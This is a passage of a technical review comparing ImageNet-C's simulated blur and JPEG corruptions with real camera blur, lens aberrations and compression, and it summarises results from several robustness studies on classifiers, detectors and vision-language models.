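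The later paper *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* used simulated low-light RAW images to train a model that outlines objects pixel by pixel. On more than 2,000 pairs of real low-light and normal-light images, the model beat the best competing methods by 4 percentage points. It also had new components for suppressing noise inside the network, so the gain can't be attributed to the simulation alone.

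Yoshimura and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between altering pictures before and after the ISP. They trained a person detector on 18,880 photographs, most of them taken in normal light. During training, they randomly changed the pictures' brightness, contrast and colour, and blurred some of them. They then tested the detector on 2,800 real photographs of extremely dark or high-contrast scenes. Strong camera shake affected about half of the test photographs. The score is average precision, which rewards finding people without false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

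| What happened during training | Simplest ISP | Adjustable simple ISP | Full ISP tuned for human viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after the ISP | 20.4 | – | 46.8 |
| Changes before the ISP, no noise correction | 43.3 | 43.8 | – |
| Noise correction for brightness and colour changes only | 43.4 | 47.9 | – |
| Noise correction for blur as well | 45.3 | 48.3 | – |

With the simplest ISP, a single tone curve, applying the changes before the curve instead of after it more than doubled the score, from 20.4 to 43.3. Part of that gain may reflect unsuitable settings, because Yoshimura and colleagues tuned the range of the post-ISP changes for the full ISP and then reused it with the simplest one. With the full ISP, for which the settings were right, post-ISP changes scored 46.8, only 1.5 points below the best RAW-based method at 48.3. This comparison is also imperfect because the two detectors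 received pictures from different ISPs, and hardware limits prevented a test of RAW changes with the full one.

The rows within a column are easier to interpret. Correct noise added 2.0 points with the simplest ISP and 4.5 with the adjustable one. But in two setups where the detector received RAW values without any ISP, realistic noise slightly lowered the score, from 35.0 to 33.7 and from 26.6 to 26.3. Yoshimura and colleagues suspect that RAW values are so hard to learn from that unrealistically clean examples help. For a detector that works on ordinary pictures, the experiment supports simulating low light before the tone curve. It covers one sensor, one main detector and one type of object, and doesn't show how much a classifier with 1,000 categories would gain.

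## How does simulated blur differ from real blur?

Blur spreads light from one pixel to others. In a real photograph, the spread depends on the lens, the distance of each object and any movement while the shutter is open. ImageNet-C instead blurs each picture using one simple rule.

### Four algorithms and their physical counterparts

The usual way to simulate blur is convolution, which spreads the value of every pixel over its neighbours according to a blur kernel. If $X$ is the sharp picture and $K$ the kernel, the blurred picture is

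$$B(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}K(u,v)\,X(i-u,\,j-v).$$

The weights in $K$ add up to 1, so the picture's overall brightness stays the same. For example, a kernel of five equal weights in a row turns a single white pixel on black into a line of five pixels with value 0.2. Convolution applies the same $K$ at every position, which assumes that every point in the scene blurs alike.

| ImageNet-C corruption | What the software does | Physical cause |
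|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | convolves the picture with a round disk | the object is nearer or farther than the distance in focus |
| Motion blur | convolves it with a straight line | the camera or an object moves during the exposure |
| Zoom blur | averages the picture with several enlarged copies | the camera moves quickly toward the subject |
| Glass blur | swaps pixels with random close neighbours, with a slight blur before and after | rough glass scatters the light |

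The disk has a sound basis. Light from one point leaves a round aperture as a cone, and if the sensor lies in front of the cone's tip or behind it, the light forms a disk there. For a simple thin lens, the radius of the disk on the sensor is

$$c=R\left|\frac{S_2-S_1}{S_2}\right|\frac{f}{S_1-f},$$

where $R$ is the radius of the aperture, $f$ the focal length, $S_1$ the distance in focus and $S_2$ the distance of the object. Lee, Kim and Cho (2026), in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, use this formula to check that the lenses in their much more detailed simulation produce a wide range of blur.

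Suppose a full-size camera with a 50 mm lens and an aperture 25 mm wide focuses on a dog 2 m away. The dog is sharp, but each point on trees 10 m away blurs into a disk with a radius of 0.26 mm on the 36 mm wide sensor, or 1.6 pixels once the picture is shrunk to 224 pixels across for a classifier. On a phone with a 4 mm lens and an aperture 2 mm wide, the blur radius for the same trees is only 0.07 pixels. Lee and colleagues report that phone pictures typically show significant defocus only for objects closer than about 0.3 m.

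ImageNet-C simulates defocus by blurring the whole image with the same disk-shaped kernel, so a dog and the trees behind it are blurred equally. This is reasonable for a distant scene that is entirely out of focus, but not for a photo with a sharp subject against a soft background, or one in which the camera focused on the trees instead of the dog.

Depth also complicates the edges of objects. A realistic simulation cuts the scene into layers by distance and combines them from back to front:

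$$B_i=K_i*C_i+(1-K_i*A_i)\,B_{i-1}.$$

Here $*$ means convolution, $C_i$ holds the colours of layer $i$, $A_i$ is 1 where the layer has content and 0 elsewhere, and $B_{i-1}$ is the result for the layers behind it. Blurring $A_i$ makes the edge of an out-of-focus object partly transparent. The software must also fill in some of the background hidden behind the object, because in a real camera light from that background can still reach the outer parts of a wide aperture.

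*Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (Sayed and Brostow, 2020) points out that motion blur in ImageNet-C always follows a straight line. A trembling hand moves the camera along a curved path, sometimes with a jerk or a reversal, so a street lamp becomes a squiggle. If the camera shifts sideways, an object at 1 m smears ten times as far across the picture as one at 10 m, whereas a small turn of the camera smears both about equally. If a dog runs across grass while the camera stays still, only the dog blurs, and its outline mixes with the grass it covered for part of the exposure.

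Zoom blur in ImageNet-C makes streaks that grow longer toward the edges of the picture, which is roughly correct. It enlarges everything by the same factor regardless of distance, so it resembles turning a zoom lens more than moving a camera. A camera that moves forward by 10 cm enlarges an object 1 m away by 11% and one 10 m away by 1%.

Simulated glass blur swaps pixels at random, so it isn't a convolution. Swapping moves whole pixel values and leaves a grainy pattern, which the slight blur afterwards only partly smooths. Real frosted glass spreads the light from each point over an area and mixes it with light from other points, so it gives smooth patches. It also blurs objects more the farther they are behind the glass.

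### Why blur belongs in linear light

Real blur mixes light before the camera applies the tone curve. ImageNet-C blurs the stored sRGB values, so the result differs from real blur even if the blur kernel is perfect.

When real blur evenly mixes fine black and white stripes, the sensor receives half as much light as it would from white, and the tone curve encodes this as about 0.73. Software that blurs the sRGB values averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5. That value represents only about 22% of the light of white, so the simulated patch is less than half as bright as the real one.

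The error is much larger around lamps. Suppose a lamp fills one pixel and is ten times brighter than the sensor's limit. In a sharp photograph, that pixel is clipped to 1. If the camera moves and smears the lamp over 20 pixels, each receives 10/20 = 0.5 of the limit, and the finished picture shows a bright streak at 0.73. Software that blurs the sharp photograph spreads the clipped value of 1 over the same 20 pixels, so each gets only 1/20 = 0.05.

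Converting the sharp picture back to linear light would correct the simulated blur on the stripes but not on the lamp, because the file no longer contains the lamp's true brightness and the simulation has to use an estimate.

### What synthetic motion blur lacks

*Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (Rim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) investigates which of these differences matter, using a purpose-built camera that records a real blurred photograph and sharp pictures of the same scene at once. A beam splitter behind a single lens sends the light to two sensors. One sensor exposes for 0.1 seconds behind a filter that passes 5% of the light, while the other takes nine sharp pictures with exposures of 0.005 seconds each. The researchers held the camera by hand, so the blur includes natural shake. Their dataset, RSBlur, has 13,358 blurred photographs of 697 outdoor scenes.

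Averaging the nine sharp pictures gives a synthetic version of the real blur. Earlier datasets for training deblurring programs consisted of averaged video frames of this kind. Rim and colleagues identified four things that such averages lack:

- Continuous movement. The nine exposures cover only 45 of the 100 milliseconds, so a moving lamp leaves a row of separate dots.
- Clipped highlights. Lamps and reflections lose their extra light before the averaging.
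- Noise. Averaging removes most of it, while a real long exposure has its own shot and read noise.
- Camera processing. Demosaicing, colour correction and the tone curve change both the blur and the noise.

They then added the missing elements one after another. First, they used software to generate intermediate frames, turning nine into 65, and averaged them in linear light. Next, they took the areas that were clipped in the sharp frames, brightened them by a random amount and clipped them again. Finally, they converted the result to a RAW image, added noise measured on the camera and ran a simple ISP. At each stage, they trained the same deblurring network from scratch and tested it on 3,360 real blurred photographs. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in dB, measured against the sharp pictures.

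| Training pictures | All test photographs | Those with clipped highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Nine frames, averaged as sRGB values | 30.12 | 28.67 |
| Nine frames, averaged in linear light | 30.90 | 29.60 |
| 65 frames, averaged in linear light | 30.20 | 29.06 |
| The same, with Gaussian noise | 31.77 | 30.28 |
| The same, with simulated highlights | 31.83 | 30.47 |
| Sensor noise and ISP instead of Gaussian noise | 32.06 | 30.74 |
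| Real blurred photographs | 32.53 | 31.20 |

The complete simulation closed about 80% of the gap between training on the crudest averages and training on real photographs. Using linear light alone added 0.78 dB. Smoother movement made the results worse at first, because averaging 65 frames removes more noise than averaging nine. It helped slightly only once both versions contained noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the 65-frame pictures gave the largest gain, 1.57 dB.

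The gain from each step depends on the network, however. With a second deblurring network, Gaussian noise added only 0.80 dB, and replacing it with sensor noise and an ISP added 2.24 dB. Among the simulations, the complete one gave both networks their highest scores, though these were slightly below their scores after training on real photographs.

Rim and colleagues also tested blur kernels, which are closer to ImageNet-C's method. They convolved sharp frames from the GoPro high-speed video dataset with random shake kernels, trained on the results, and tested on RealBlur, a set of real photographs taken mostly in low light. Kernels applied in linear light gave 29.28 dB. Adding noise raised this to 29.50, simulated highlights to 30.40, and the noise and processing of the right camera to 30.75. Training on RealBlur's own photographs gave 30.79. In this test, using one kernel for the whole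 picture therefore worked almost as well as training on real photographs, provided that the software handled light, noise and processing correctly. Highlights made the biggest difference, as expected in scenes with lamps.

Real blur depends partly on which camera took the picture. On BSD, a different real dataset, the same camera settings lowered the score from 30.31 to 29.72 dB. Training on real photographs from the wrong camera also worked poorly. A network trained on RealBlur reached 29.67 dB on BSD, compared with 33.35 dB for one trained on BSD.

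The researchers also used the paired pictures to measure resemblance directly, and the result depended on the measure. Compared pixel by pixel, plain averages were closer to the real blurred photographs, scoring 35.74 dB against 33.18 dB for the complete simulation. This is because random noise never matches the real noise at each pixel, so a clean picture comes closer. The complete simulation was much closer in the distribution of its errors, with a divergence of 0.33 against 1.01 for plain averages, where 0 means identical distributions. Training on the complete simulation also gave better deblurring, which suggests that a pixel-by-pixel comparison doesn't reliably show how realistic simulated blur is.

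### Detecting objects in shaken photographs

Sayed and Brostow studied how blur affects object detection, rather than deblurring, using the standard detector Faster R-CNN. To imitate a hand-held camera, their software moved a point with random accelerations, a pull back toward the start and occasional jerks, and used the point's path as the blur kernel. They simulated three kinds of movement (nervous, back-and-forth and almost straight) and five exposure lengths, with 12,000 kernels for each combination. The detector's average precision fell from 58.5 on sharp pictures to 4.6 at the longest exposure. Training mostly on blurred pictures raised the score at the longest exposure to 31.4.

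A blur kernel that starts at the centre and runs to the right moves the whole object to the right, so the box drawn on the sharp picture no longer fits. This is a problem for detectors but not for classifiers. The researchers corrected it by centring each kernel on its average position, which raised detection scores by as much as 8 to 10 points with the most severe blur. They made detection easier still by enlarging the boxes to cover every position the object had occupied.

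A test on real blur used 4,738 pairs of sharp and blurred photographs from RealBlur. The objects in them had not been labelled, so the boxes a stronger detector produced on the sharp photographs served as the reference labels.

| Detector | Sharp photographs | Really blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.4 | 29.0 |
| Original, with deblurring first | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Trained with AugMix, without geometric changes | 43.9 | 29.6 |
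| Trained with uncentred shake kernels | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| Trained with centred shake kernels | 40.9 | 35.6 |
| Trained with centred kernels and AugMix | 42.8 | 36.8 |

This is good evidence that training on synthetic blur helps with real blur. Training with synthetic shake recovered about half of the performance the detector had lost to real blur, while AugMix, a general-purpose augmentation, recovered very little by itself. The reference boxes came from another detector and contain its mistakes, but every row was scored against the same boxes.

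Sayed and Brostow didn't train a detector on straight-line kernels like those in ImageNet-C, which might have worked equally well, so their result isn't evidence that curved paths are necessary. The other two datasets in their comparison, GoPro and REDS, contain averaged video frames and lack most of the features that Rim and colleagues later found to matter.

### Blur that follows the scene's depth

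*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) accounts for distance, which ImageNet-C leaves out. Its software uses the depth of every pixel, either taken from a 3D scan or estimated by a network. For defocus, it splits the picture into layers, keeps either the nearest or the farthest part sharp and blurs the others according to their distance from it. For camera movement, it turns the picture into a 3D point cloud, moves a virtual camera through the scene and averages the views, so near objects smear more than far ones. A network fills in the areas that the original picture didn't show.

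As evidence that their defocus blur is realistic, Kar and colleagues compared it with the blur from Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual-effects program. They applied each blur to 200 images from Hypersim, a dataset with precise depth data, and ran a network that estimates surface orientation on both versions. The network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. Errors under ImageNet-C's defocus blur correlated less strongly with those under After Effects, as did errors under shot noise, which they included as a control. In another test, they replaced true depth with estimated depth, and the errors still had a correlation of 0.79.

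But After Effects, a program made for film-makers, also simulates blur rather than measuring it from a real lens. The comparison shows that a simple simulation behaves like a more elaborate one for a single network, on a task that has little to do with naming objects. The researchers chose this comparison because labelled photographs with real blur were scarce.

Their training results have the same limitation. Augmentation with ImageNet-C's corruptions reduced a network's error on the After Effects pictures from 7.84 to 6.50, and adding the depth-based versions reduced it to 4.94. On OASIS, a set of ordinary photographs, the same two steps changed the angular error from 24.4 to 23.7 and then to 24.7 degrees. For pictures with real blur, taken from a camera and from YouTube, Kar and colleagues give only examples to judge by eye.

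*Omnidata* (2021) had already reported that networks for estimating surface orientation did better on both refocused and uniformly blurred pictures when trained with depth-based refocusing than when trained with uniform blur. For classifiers, Kar and colleagues made a version of ImageNet using estimated depth and found broadly the same trends as on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. For example, the training method ANT beat AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two were about equal on the depth-based version.

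### Lens flaws and the ranking of classifiers

A disk models the blur of a perfect lens that is out of focus. Real lenses also have aberrations, so light from one point doesn't meet at one point even at best focus. Astigmatism stretches the point in one direction, coma gives it a tail, and spherical aberration surrounds it with a halo. The kernel usually gets larger and less symmetrical toward the corners of the frame. It also differs between red, green and blue, which produces coloured fringes. In one of Müller and colleagues' examples, white petals stay white under the disk but get reddish and bluish edges with more realistic kernels.

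Optics can predict such kernels. Let $W(x,y)$ be the number of wavelengths by which light passing through the point $(x,y)$ of the aperture is ahead of or behind its ideal position. The kernel is then

$$K=\left|\mathcal{F}\left\{P(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i W(x,y)}\right\}\right|^2,$$

where $P$ is 1 inside the aperture and 0 outside, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. Engineers write $W$ as a sum of standard shapes, the Zernike polynomials, each of which corresponds to a particular aberration.

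Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) used this method in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* to build OpticsBench, a benchmark with four aberration corruptions at five severity levels. They adjusted each kernel until it removed about as much detail as ImageNet-C's disk at the same level, so any difference in accuracy should come from the kernel's shape and colours, not its size. They acknowledge that real blur across a whole picture is usually smaller than the strongest levels, although a distant pedestrian a few dozen pixels tall can be degraded that badly.

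Müller and colleagues tested 70 networks and compared their ranking under each lens aberration with their ranking under disk-shaped blur. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.276. If there are no ties, this means the rankings agree on the order of about 64% of network pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They conclude that the disk is a weak proxy for other kinds of lens blur.

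The figure is surprisingly low for networks that range from small and old to large and recent, since differences in general accuracy alone should make the rankings more alike. The rankings agreed more closely in a smaller experiment in the same paper, where Müller and colleagues trained five networks on 100 of ImageNet's categories and tested them on the same corruptions. At severity level 3, the ranking under each aberration matched the ranking under disk blur except for one swapped pair (a tau of 0.8). The swapped networks were only 0.2 or 1.1 points apart under disk blur. Five networks are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that disk blur separates clearly better networks from clearly worse ones and fails mainly when networks perform similarly.

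Training gave a more consistent result. The researchers retrained the five networks with aberration kernels but without the disk. For ResNeXt50 at severity level 3, accuracy rose from 23.0% to 55.9% under astigmatism and from 25.3% to 49.5% under the disk. EfficientNet gained 14.4 points under astigmatism and 6.8 under the disk. What a network learns from one kernel shape therefore partly carries over to another.

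OpticsBench tests one type of aberration at a time, whereas a real lens combines several. A follow-up, *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025), therefore computes kernels for 100 photographic lenses, selected from 718 published designs to cover the range of quality. The software traced light of three colours through every glass element to several positions in the frame. Accuracy again varied considerably between models and kernels, and the paper again concludes that the disk is a weak proxy.

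These aberrations are calculated from lens designs rather than measured on real lenses. Müller and colleagues argue that real lenses differ from their designs only by manufacturing tolerances. But in their introduction they list tolerances, heat and ageing as reasons why car cameras lose sharpness, so real lenses may be less sharp than their designs. Both benchmarks also apply their blur kernels to finished ImageNet pictures, in which highlights are already clipped. Checking the rankings against real blur would require labelled blurry photographs, such as the small collection Real Blurry Images.

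### Defocus from lens design to finished picture

The most complete simulation so far includes nearly everything the earlier ones left out. Lee and colleagues started with sharp RAW photographs, estimated their depth and chose from 700 lens designs. They computed a separate blur kernel for each depth layer, blurred the layers in linear light with brightened highlights, added noise and ran an ISP. This produced CLDefocus, a set of 40,000 training pairs. To measure what each part contributes, they trained deblurring networks on reduced versions and tested them on RealDOF, a small set of photographs with real defocus.

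| Training pictures | Score on real defocus (dB) |
|---|---|
| Complete simulation | 24.74 |
| One depth for each picture | 24.54 |
| No RAW noise or ISP, blur applied to sRGB values | 23.49 |
| Gaussian kernels instead of lens kernels | 22.34 |

Kernel shape mattered most here, whereas Rim and colleagues had nearly matched real training data with simple random kernels for camera shake. The comparison was with Gaussian kernels, which fade out gradually, so we can't infer from it how much ImageNet-C's sharper-edged disk would lose. Depth made little difference to the average score, but the network trained without it left visible errors at object edges.

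Training on real photographs from one Canon camera gave 25.03 dB on RealDOF, slightly more than training on the simulation. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the reference pictures. A photographer has to take the sharp reference as a second picture with a narrower aperture, and leaves move and the brightness changes between the two shots. Some references are also still slightly blurred, so a network that restores more detail than the reference contains gets a lower score. This explanation is plausible, but it favours their own data. On a third set of real photographs, RTF, the simulation scored higher, with 26.62 dB against 25.95 dB. On 100 pictures from a Samsung phone, it came first on four of five automatic measures of picture quality.

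They also tested segmentation, which is closer to recognition. They ran SAM 2, a network that outlines objects, on RealDOF's sharp pictures and on the defocused versions. The two sets of outlines overlapped by 0.769 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Deblurring the defocused pictures with a network trained on SYNDOF, an older dataset with simplified blur, didn't help, leaving the overlap at 0.761. Training on the Canon photographs raised it to 0.867, and training on CLDefocus, a detailed simulation, raised it to 0.871. For this task, the detailed simulation was as useful as real training photographs.

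## Does benchmark JPEG match the compression that pictures really undergo?

ImageNet-C imitates the physical processes that cause noise and blur, but its JPEG corruption uses the same algorithm as cameras and websites, so it produces real JPEG artefacts. How well these match the artefacts in everyday photographs depends on how strongly the benchmark compresses images and on what else happens to a real picture before and after compression.

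### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG saves space mainly by storing fine detail less precisely, because people hardly notice small errors in it. The encoder works as follows:

1. Colour conversion. The encoder replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one brightness value, $Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$, and two colour values that measure how far blue and red differ from it.
2. Chroma subsampling. Many encoders average the colour values over squares of 2 by 2 pixels, a setting called 4:2:0. With the 4:4:4 setting, every pixel keeps its own colour.
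3. Blocks. The encoder cuts the brightness and colour channels into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from each value, so that mid-grey brightness becomes 0.
4. Cosine transform. The encoder describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine chequerboard.
5. Quantisation. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Nearly all the remaining loss happens here.
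6. Packing. It stores the whole numbers compactly, without further loss.

The strength of a pattern is its coefficient. If $f(x,y)$ are the values in a block, the coefficient for the pattern with horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$ is

$$F(u,v)=\frac{C(u)\,C(v)}{4}\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$

where $C(0)=1/\sqrt{2}$ and $C$ is 1 for all other frequencies.

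Suppose a block of the dog's fur contains faint vertical stripes with a coefficient of 37, which lighten and darken the fur by about 6 levels out of 255. In the JPEG standard's example table, the base step for this pattern is 16. The widely used library libjpeg multiplies the base step by $(200-2q)/100$ when the quality setting $q$ is 50 or more, and by $50/q$ when it is lower. Quality 90 gives a step of 3.2, which rounds to 3. The encoder divides 37 by 3 and stores the rounded result, 12. The decoder multiplies 12 by 3 to get 36, so the stripes survive almost unchanged. Quality 10 gives a step of 80, and 37/80 rounds to 0, so the stripes disappear.

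### The benchmark's settings

In yamle's copy of the code, ImageNet-C's JPEG corruption saves each picture once, at quality 25, 18, 15, 10 or 7 for severity levels 1 to 5. The table compares these settings with two milder ones.

| Setting | Step | 37 becomes | Smallest change in a block's average brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 90 | 3 | 36 | 0.4 levels |
| Quality 75 | 8 | 40 | 1 level |
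| Severity level 1 (quality 25) | 32 | 32 | 4 levels |
| Severity level 2 (quality 18) | 44 | 44 | 5.5 levels |
| Severity level 3 (quality 15) | 53 | 53 | 6.6 levels |
| Severity level 4 (quality 10) | 80 | 0 | 10 levels |
| Severity level 5 (quality 7) | 114 | 0 | 14.3 levels |

The last column comes from the coefficient of the uniform pattern, which is eight times the block's average brightness and also has a base step of 16. At severity level 5, that average can take only 19 values, so a smooth evening sky breaks up into visible squares.

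Ordinary software compresses images much less than the benchmark does. Pillow, the image library that the benchmark's code uses, saves JPEGs at quality 75 by default. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, used qualities of 75, 85 and 95 to study differences that people may not notice. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, chose 80 for mild compression, 50 for medium and 20 for severe. ImageNet-C's mildest setting is close to VLM-RobustBench's harshest. None of these numbers comes from a survey of cameras or websites, so they give only a rough idea of how far the benchmark is from normal use.

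At the same severity level, the same code uses a higher JPEG quality for smaller pictures. The quality runs from 65 down to 25 for pictures 64 pixels wide, and from 80 down to 40 for pictures 32 pixels wide. One JPEG block spans a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel picture but only 1/28 of a 224-pixel one, so the same quality setting does more damage to the smaller picture.

### What a single compression leaves out

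The quality scale is a convention of libjpeg and programs that copy it. The JPEG format lets each file include its own table of quantization steps, and camera makers can design tables that don't match any libjpeg setting. Two files of the same size can therefore have lost different detail.

Image size matters more, because shrinking a photograph after compression removes much of the JPEG error. Going from 4,000 to 224 pixels across merges an area of about five JPEG blocks into each new pixel. Errors within the blocks largely cancel, leaving mainly errors in each block's average brightness, which are at most half a level at quality 75. ImageNet-C adds its JPEG artefacts, like its noise, after shrinking the image, so the shrinking does not reduce them. This is a reasonable model of a thumbnail that a website has shrunk and then heavily compressed, but a poor model of a photograph straight from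 a phone.

Real pictures also go through several compressions, and the losses can add up. Suppose a phone saves the dog's photograph at quality 75 and a website saves it again at quality 65, where the step is 11. The coefficient of 37 becomes 40 and then 44, an error of 7. Saving the original once at quality 65 would have given 33, an error of 4. Saving the phone's picture again at quality 75 would add little error, because 40 is already a multiple of the step at that quality, but only if the blocks stay in the same place. If someone crops three pixels off the left edge or resizes the picture, the new blocks no longer line up with the old ones, and the edges of the old blocks become detail that the encoder has to store.

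*Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (Ehrlich, 2021) cites experiments by Mandelli and colleagues that used several quality settings and misaligned crops. All the networks did worse on low-quality pictures, but those that classified objects and scenes tended to be less affected than those that identified the camera model or detected generated images.

Other formats produce different artefacts from JPEG. Many phones can save HEIC files, and websites often convert pictures to WebP or AVIF. All three use methods from video compression. The encoder predicts each block from its surroundings and stores the difference. The decoder then usually smooths the edges between blocks, so strong compression tends to leave soft smears instead of JPEG's squares. In a video, the encoder also predicts blocks from other frames, which can carry errors from one frame to the next.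 Neural codecs replace these hand-designed steps with networks, some of which generate plausible texture in place of lost detail.

ImageNet-C's nearest equivalent to lost resolution is pixelation. At severity level 5, the software shrinks a 224-pixel picture to 56 pixels, then enlarges it again by turning each pixel into a 4 by 4 square. Phones and websites normally interpolate between pixels, which gives a soft picture without these square edges. The edges may themselves lower models' accuracy. In experiments by Saxena and colleagues, pixelating a picture at 20% of its width lowered accuracy more than reducing it to 15%, even though the reduced picture keeps fewer pixels. Pixelation lowered accuracy by 6.1 points and reduction by 4.9 in one family of models, and by 13.0 and 9.7 points in another.

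*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer processing histories to test programs that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real ones. Its software draws on 35 operations in 11 groups, including ordinary compression, neural codecs and repeated compression in mixed formats. It picks one to five groups for each picture and applies one operation from each, in random order and mostly at moderate strength. After training on the dataset, one detector, DIRE, scored 0.973 on unprocessed test pictures and 0.779 on processed ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

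These chains also contain blur, noise and deliberate attacks, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of compression alone. It also doesn't predict how much a classifier's performance would fall, because detectors of generated pictures often depend on faint traces in the pixels, which are much easier to destroy than the outline of a dog. The chains are also simulated, although Gushchin and colleagues mention two other datasets for the same task, TrueFake and RRDataset, that consider transmission through social platforms.

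### The hidden compression in ImageNet-C's files

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as JPEG files, and this compression affects every corruption, not only noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measured its effect in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They ran the corruption code themselves and passed the results to the network directly from memory, then repeated the test with the released files. They tested two versions of the classifier InceptionV3, one with ordinary training and one trained on pictures with added Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severity levels.

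| Corruption | Ordinary training, from memory | Ordinary training, released files | Noise training, from memory | Noise training, released files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.0 | 33.1 |

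Training on noise improved accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27.2 points when the pictures were uncompressed in memory, but by only 3.7 points on the compressed files that were released. At severity level 5, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% on the uncompressed pictures to 10% on the compressed ones. The two versions look almost the same to a person. In one example, the network recognised a space shuttle with 99% confidence in the uncompressed version but called the compressed version a submarine.

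Chroma subsampling may explain part of this. If the encoder averages colour over four pixels, the benchmark's independent colour errors become half as strong, and all four pixels share them. The noise in the saved files then differs somewhat from the noise the network was trained on, which was independent from pixel to pixel.

Ford and colleagues attribute the whole difference to compression artefacts. This is convincing for noise but less so for defocus blur, because a blurred picture has little fine detail for JPEG to alter, yet the ordinary network still lost 9.2 points. The two versions may also have differed in cropping or resizing. Such details are easy to get wrong, and the release notes for TensorFlow's re-creation of ImageNet-C list fixes to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding.

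The storage format even changed which network scored higher. In the mildest fog, the ordinary network led by 67.3% to 65.1% on images held in memory, but the noise-trained one led by 62.9% to 61.3% on the released JPEG files. The ranking also reversed for the mildest contrast corruption. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and Ford and colleagues warn that earlier published results, including those of Hendrycks and Dietterich, used the released files. CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark with 32-pixel pictures, avoids the problem by storing uncompressed pixel values.

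Cameras also compress noise after it arises, so the hidden compression makes the released files more realistic in this respect than the noise formulas alone. It is more worrying that a network trained on independent noise lost most of its advantage after a change that people can barely see, because demosaicing and noise reduction alter real noise much more.

### Compression and resizing in vision-language models

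Classifiers of InceptionV3's generation are quite sensitive to the JPEG corruption itself. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 75.9% on clean images to an average of 56.2% across the five JPEG levels, applied in memory. Saxena and colleagues got a very different result with recent vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They applied 49 kinds of simulated change to pictures from MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require looking at the picture. None of the pictures in the test had a documented history of real damage.

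The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the four model families.

| Change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Enlargement by 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Enlargement by 3 | 13.1 | 17.6 |
| Enlargement by 6 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Compression hardly affected these models even at quality 20, which falls between ImageNet-C's first and second severity levels. Newer training probably helps, but the test is also easier in some ways. Choosing among a few written answers requires less fine detail than telling 1,000 categories apart, and many of the questions can be answered without the picture. So the result doesn't show that JPEG has stopped being a problem for classifiers.

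Enlargement causes far greater losses. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are fragile to resampling, which means any recalculation of a picture on a new pixel grid. They suggest that interpolation artefacts disturb the small patches that the models divide a picture into. If they are right, ordinary resizing by websites would be a more serious threat than compression, and pixelation is the only ImageNet-C corruption that covers it.

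But interpolation alone is an unlikely cause of such large losses. Enlarging a picture keeps nearly all its information, whereas reducing it to 15% of its width discards about 98% of the pixels, and the two families lost only 4.9 and 9.7 points from that reduction. The nine models in the main comparison lost between 44 and 51 points without the picture, so sixfold enlargement destroyed well over half of the picture's usefulness. A loss that large would make sense if the software cropped the enlarged picture to its original size, because only 1/36 of the scene would remain. Saxena and colleagues don't specify how they fitted the enlarged pictures to the models' input. Until someone repeats the test with the whole scene in view, it is weak evidence about the resizing that photographs normally undergo.

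### Traces of compression and camera in visual encoders

Mild compression can affect a network without destroying any detail it needs. Ramos and colleagues studied 47 visual encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They compressed ImageNet pictures in six ways, combining qualities of 75, 85 and 95 with 4:2:0 or 4:4:4 colour, and trained a simple linear classifier to identify the setting from the encoder's numbers. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, but accuracy could exceed 80% with encoders such as CLIP, which learn by matching pictures to captions. This part of the study was a simulation, and the pictures had already been processed in unknown ways.

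To find out whether these traces interfere with recognition, Ramos and colleagues labelled each test picture using the training pictures most similar to it. Accuracy was typically only slightly lower when the training pictures all had a different setting from the test picture, or a random mixture of settings, than when they all had the same setting as it. But accuracy fell substantially for some encoders when only the training pictures of other classes shared the test picture's setting. For example, the test picture might be a beagle saved at quality 75, with the other beagles at 95 and all other breeds and objects at 75. The search then often returned pictures with matching compression instead of matching content. JPEG had a larger effect than sharpening or resizing.

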